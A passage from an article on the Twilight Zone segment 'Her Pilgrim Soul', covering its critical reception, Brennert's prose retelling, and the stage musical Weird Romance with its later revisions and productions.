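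Reviewers praise the hologram most. Den of Geek considers the set design and effects easily the best in any of Craven's segments. /Film, however, thinks the science fiction cannot make up for a corny story.

All three reviews complain about the length. Den of Geek doubts that the story needs "nearly a full-hour", and Genre Snaps loses patience after the miscarriage, when Nola and Kevin go on "talking and talking (and talking and talking)". One admirer on IMDb remembers its 40 minutes as "a touching little half hour", so how long it feels apparently depends on how much the viewer likes it. The best defence of the length also comes from Den of Geek, which finds the story more affecting as more of Nola's life goes by. A much shorter version would probably have to hurry through her old age, which Robert never saw.

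The critics disagree about the acting. /Film complains that Craven lets his cast "veer into melodramatics". Genre Snaps calls Twomey "pretty awesome", especially since she is translucent and purple and has to compete with the music. The blogger finds the younger Nolas "cringe-inducingly awful" but thinks Tabori keeps Kevin believable. The two reviewers may have different scenes in mind, since the one where Nola screams in pain is close to melodrama, unlike the one where she plays chess.

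Both reviews criticise the music. /Film describes a "weepy score" that would have sounded cheesy in a soap opera of the time. Genre Snaps calls it "insipidly sweet" and says the first five notes of one often-repeated cue are from *Star Wars*. Both call the segment mawkish, seemingly in large part because of the score. /Film concedes that the script is "heartfelt enough" but blames "a few disastrous choices" in the telling. Its reviewer also finds the plot overfamiliar and much prefers *Portrait of Jennie*.

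The Genre Snaps blogger objects as much to the segment's being part of *The Twilight Zone* as to the segment itself, and jokes about needing a keyboard shortcut to type that an episode was fine but not what one wants from the series. Replying to a reader, the blogger counted nine sentimental segments among the 24 reviewed so far, and thought the original series had used such stories only occasionally. The blogger does not object to all sentiment, though, and praises "A Message from Charity", a tender story about a telepathic bond between a modern boy and an eighteenth-century girl.

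Genre Snaps also guesses that the segment drove away many remaining fans of the original series. At least one such fan, writing on IMDb in 2020, found it just as moving as "The Trouble with Templeton", an episode of the original series in which a man's dead wife and friends act out parts to help him let go of them. We can't judge how the 1985 audience felt from one viewer's reaction, but *The Twilight Zone* had already featured consoling ghosts in that earlier episode.

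### Rankings and lasting affection

TV Insider's *The 4 Best ‘Twilight Zone’ Episodes From All 4 Versions* ranks the hour containing "Her Pilgrim Soul" third for the 1985 to 1989 series. The hour containing "Examination Day" and "A Message from Charity" is first, and the series premiere, which Craven also directed, is fourth. TV Insider calls its choices the "highest-appraised" episodes but gives no scores and does not say whose appraisals it used. Because it ranks whole hours, "I of Newton", which shared the hour with "Her Pilgrim Soul", deserves some of the credit.

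The other lists are weaker evidence. Den of Geek includes "Her Pilgrim Soul" among fifteen highlights of the revival, but that list includes all seven of Craven's segments. /Film ranks "Chameleon" last among the seven and says only Craven completists need to see any of them. Fandom's *The Twilight Zone (1985)* calls "Her Pilgrim Soul" "widely acclaimed", which is too strong a description of one warm review, one mixed and one hostile.

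Some viewers have stayed very fond of the segment. One IMDb reviewer couldn't buy a copy, so taped it from a cable repeat and later transferred it to DVD before doing the same with the family videos. Another had seen it only once, found it years later in a sale bin and was relieved that it held up. Others disliked it, including one who titled a review "Sentimental garbage". People who review a single episode decades later are hardly a fair sample of its audience.

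### The prose version

Brennert retold the story in prose as the title piece of *Her Pilgrim Soul: And Other Stories*, which Tor Books published in December 1990. The book contains eight stories, three of which had also appeared on *The Twilight Zone*. The collection ranges from a story about a Siren from Greek myth who sings in an island cabaret to one about a flying alien who works as an editor at *Life* magazine. In 1991, Brennert won a Nebula Award, one of the main American prizes for science fiction, for a different story, "Ma Qui".

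In Publishers Weekly's summary of the title story, Kevin works in "the Media Lab", presumably the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and not for Holotechnics, which suggests at least one change from the broadcast. Nola would then be in a university's machine, and a university might be less likely than a company to look for a way to make money from her. In the review she first appears as a baby, in a column of stars and violet light, but the reviewer may have left out the fetus to save space.

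According to Publishers Weekly, Nola's aim is "to recall Kev to the real world". The review does not mention Robert or the earlier marriage, probably to avoid giving away the ending. Without them, the story sounds like a warning about overwork.

Publishers Weekly praises the collection for its "stunning visual effects" and for the way its characters' feelings become entangled with detailed technology. Visual effects are an odd thing to praise in prose, but Brennert had some advantages on the page. He could make Nola transparent without a black cylinder, and he could move readers without a musical score.

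### *Weird Romance*

The stage musical *Weird Romance* pairs "Her Pilgrim Soul" with "The Girl Who Was Plugged In", a one-act musical based on a story by James Tiptree Jr. Alan Menken, the composer of *Little Shop of Horrors* and Disney's *The Little Mermaid*, wrote the score, and David Spencer wrote the lyrics. Brennert wrote the script of "Her Pilgrim Soul" alone and that of the Tiptree act with Spencer, according to Playbill's *Songs Added to Menken & Spencer's Sci-Fi Musical, Weird Romance*.

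The musical *Weird Romance* opened off-Broadway at the WPA Theatre in New York on 12 May 1992, directed by Barry Harman, according to its licensing company, Concord Theatricals. BroadwayWorld lists 2 July as the closing date, a run of just over seven weeks. Nine performers shared all the parts.

#### P. Burke and Nola

Tiptree was the pen name of Alice Sheldon, whose novella appeared in 1973 and won a Hugo Award the next year. It is set in a future where advertising is illegal, so companies sell goods by having celebrities use them. Philadelphia Burke, known as P. Burke, is a seventeen-year-old disfigured by a glandular disease. After she attempts suicide, a company recruits her to operate Delphi, a beautiful girl it has grown without a working brain. Burke controls Delphi by satellite from a laboratory, and Delphi becomes a star.

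Paul Isham, a network executive's son, falls in love with Delphi, and Burke loves him back. When he finds signs of the control system, he assumes Delphi is an ordinary girl the company has enslaved with implants. He breaks into the laboratory, sees Burke among the machines and tears out her wires, which kills her. The company then finds Delphi another operator.

Concord Theatricals describes a slightly different plot for the musical, in which the company transplants a homeless woman's soul into a female android. This makes the Tiptree act more like Brennert's, since both involve a soul in a machine. In the novella, Burke never leaves her own body, and her tragedy depends on her still being in it when Paul arrives.

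Burke uses a manufactured body, Delphi, that Paul can touch, but he does not know that Burke exists. He kills the person he loves because he has only ever seen her as Delphi. Nola has no body, so Kevin can never hold her, but the woman he sees and hears is the one he is talking to. He could not make Paul's mistake, because Nola has no hidden body that he might fail to recognize.

An Aisle Say page promoting a later staging reproduces a theatre's description of the two stories, which contrasts "the folly of love's outer trappings" in Tiptree's with a deeper love "held within" in Brennert's. This contrast is a little too tidy, since Nola, though made of light, is lovely to look at when Kevin falls for her. But Delphi's owners would hardly have let their star grow old, as Nola does in front of Kevin.

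The two paired stories also differ in who controls the machine. Delphi's makers built her to sell things, and Burke can be Delphi only while she does as they ask. Nola appears uninvited, makes her own telephone call and leaves when she is ready. The company still has Delphi after Burke dies, but nobody can keep Nola's image running once she has gone.

The 1992 casting probably strengthened the connection. In *Weird Romance*, a review of the cast album, Christenfeld names Ellen Greene and Jonathan Hadary as the leads in both acts. BroadwayWorld lists Nola together with P. Burke and gives Delphi to another performer. So Greene seems to have played both P. Burke, whom the company hides from view, and Nola, who exists only as an image.

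#### Reception and the cast album

Concord Theatricals quotes *The New York Times* as calling the show "a melodious musical about buried memory and reincarnation". It also quotes *USA Today*, whose critic dared any believer in New Age philosophy to resist "Her Pilgrim Soul". Concord licenses the show and chooses quotations to sell it, so the full reviews may be less favorable. Both quotations concern Brennert's act, since reincarnation plays no part in Tiptree's story.

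*USA Today*'s critic praised the songs' "emotional sincerity". Genre Snaps and /Film found much the same quality hard to bear on television, but audiences expect characters in a musical to sing about their feelings. Menken's score also replaced the music that both reviewers disliked.

Columbia released the cast album in 1993, and Christenfeld gives it four stars out of five. He ranks the score among Menken's "most dazzling and sophisticated" work and singles out "Another Woman" and "Someone Else Is Waiting" from "Her Pilgrim Soul". He likes "Amazing Penetration" less, writing that it "will never be found on a greatest hits album".

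The recording did more for the show than its short run had. Aisle Say credits the album with launching dozens of stock and amateur productions, and calls *Weird Romance* the favourite musical that thousands of people have never seen. This is promotional copy, but Playbill also reported that theatres around the country were reviving the show, though it had not yet had a high-profile return.

#### The revisions of 2003 and 2004

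Around 2000, the director of a small London production contacted Spencer, who took this as "the perfect excuse for fixing those things that had always bugged me". Menken agreed to write new music. The revised show had script changes and two added songs that the writers had intended for 1992 but not used. One of them, "It's a Night", had been only a lyric until Menken set it to music for London.

When Spencer heard that the Spirit of Broadway Theater in Norwich, Connecticut, had licensed the musical, he called its artistic director and offered him the new material. The production opened on 5 November 2003 in an 83-seat theatre, and Playbill reported that it was the first in the United States to use the changes. Spencer hoped news of the production would attract more interest.

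The revised version reached New York the following April, when the York Theatre gave five performances over three days with a cast led by Karen Ziemba, a Tony Award winner. These were staged readings with minimal sets and costumes, part of the York's series of neglected musicals. The new material had already been used in London and Norwich, so Playbill's description of the event as the New York debut is more accurate than Aisle Say's claim that it was the revised show's world premiere. *Weird Romance* had still not had a commercial production in the city.

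Film and television producers have since shown more interest in Tiptree's story than in Brennert's. The Sci Fi Channel adapted it for television in 1998, and the director Jennifer Kent planned to begin shooting a film version in November 2026, with Sophie Thatcher as both Burke and Delphi. Later versions of "Her Pilgrim Soul" have depended much more on Brennert himself.
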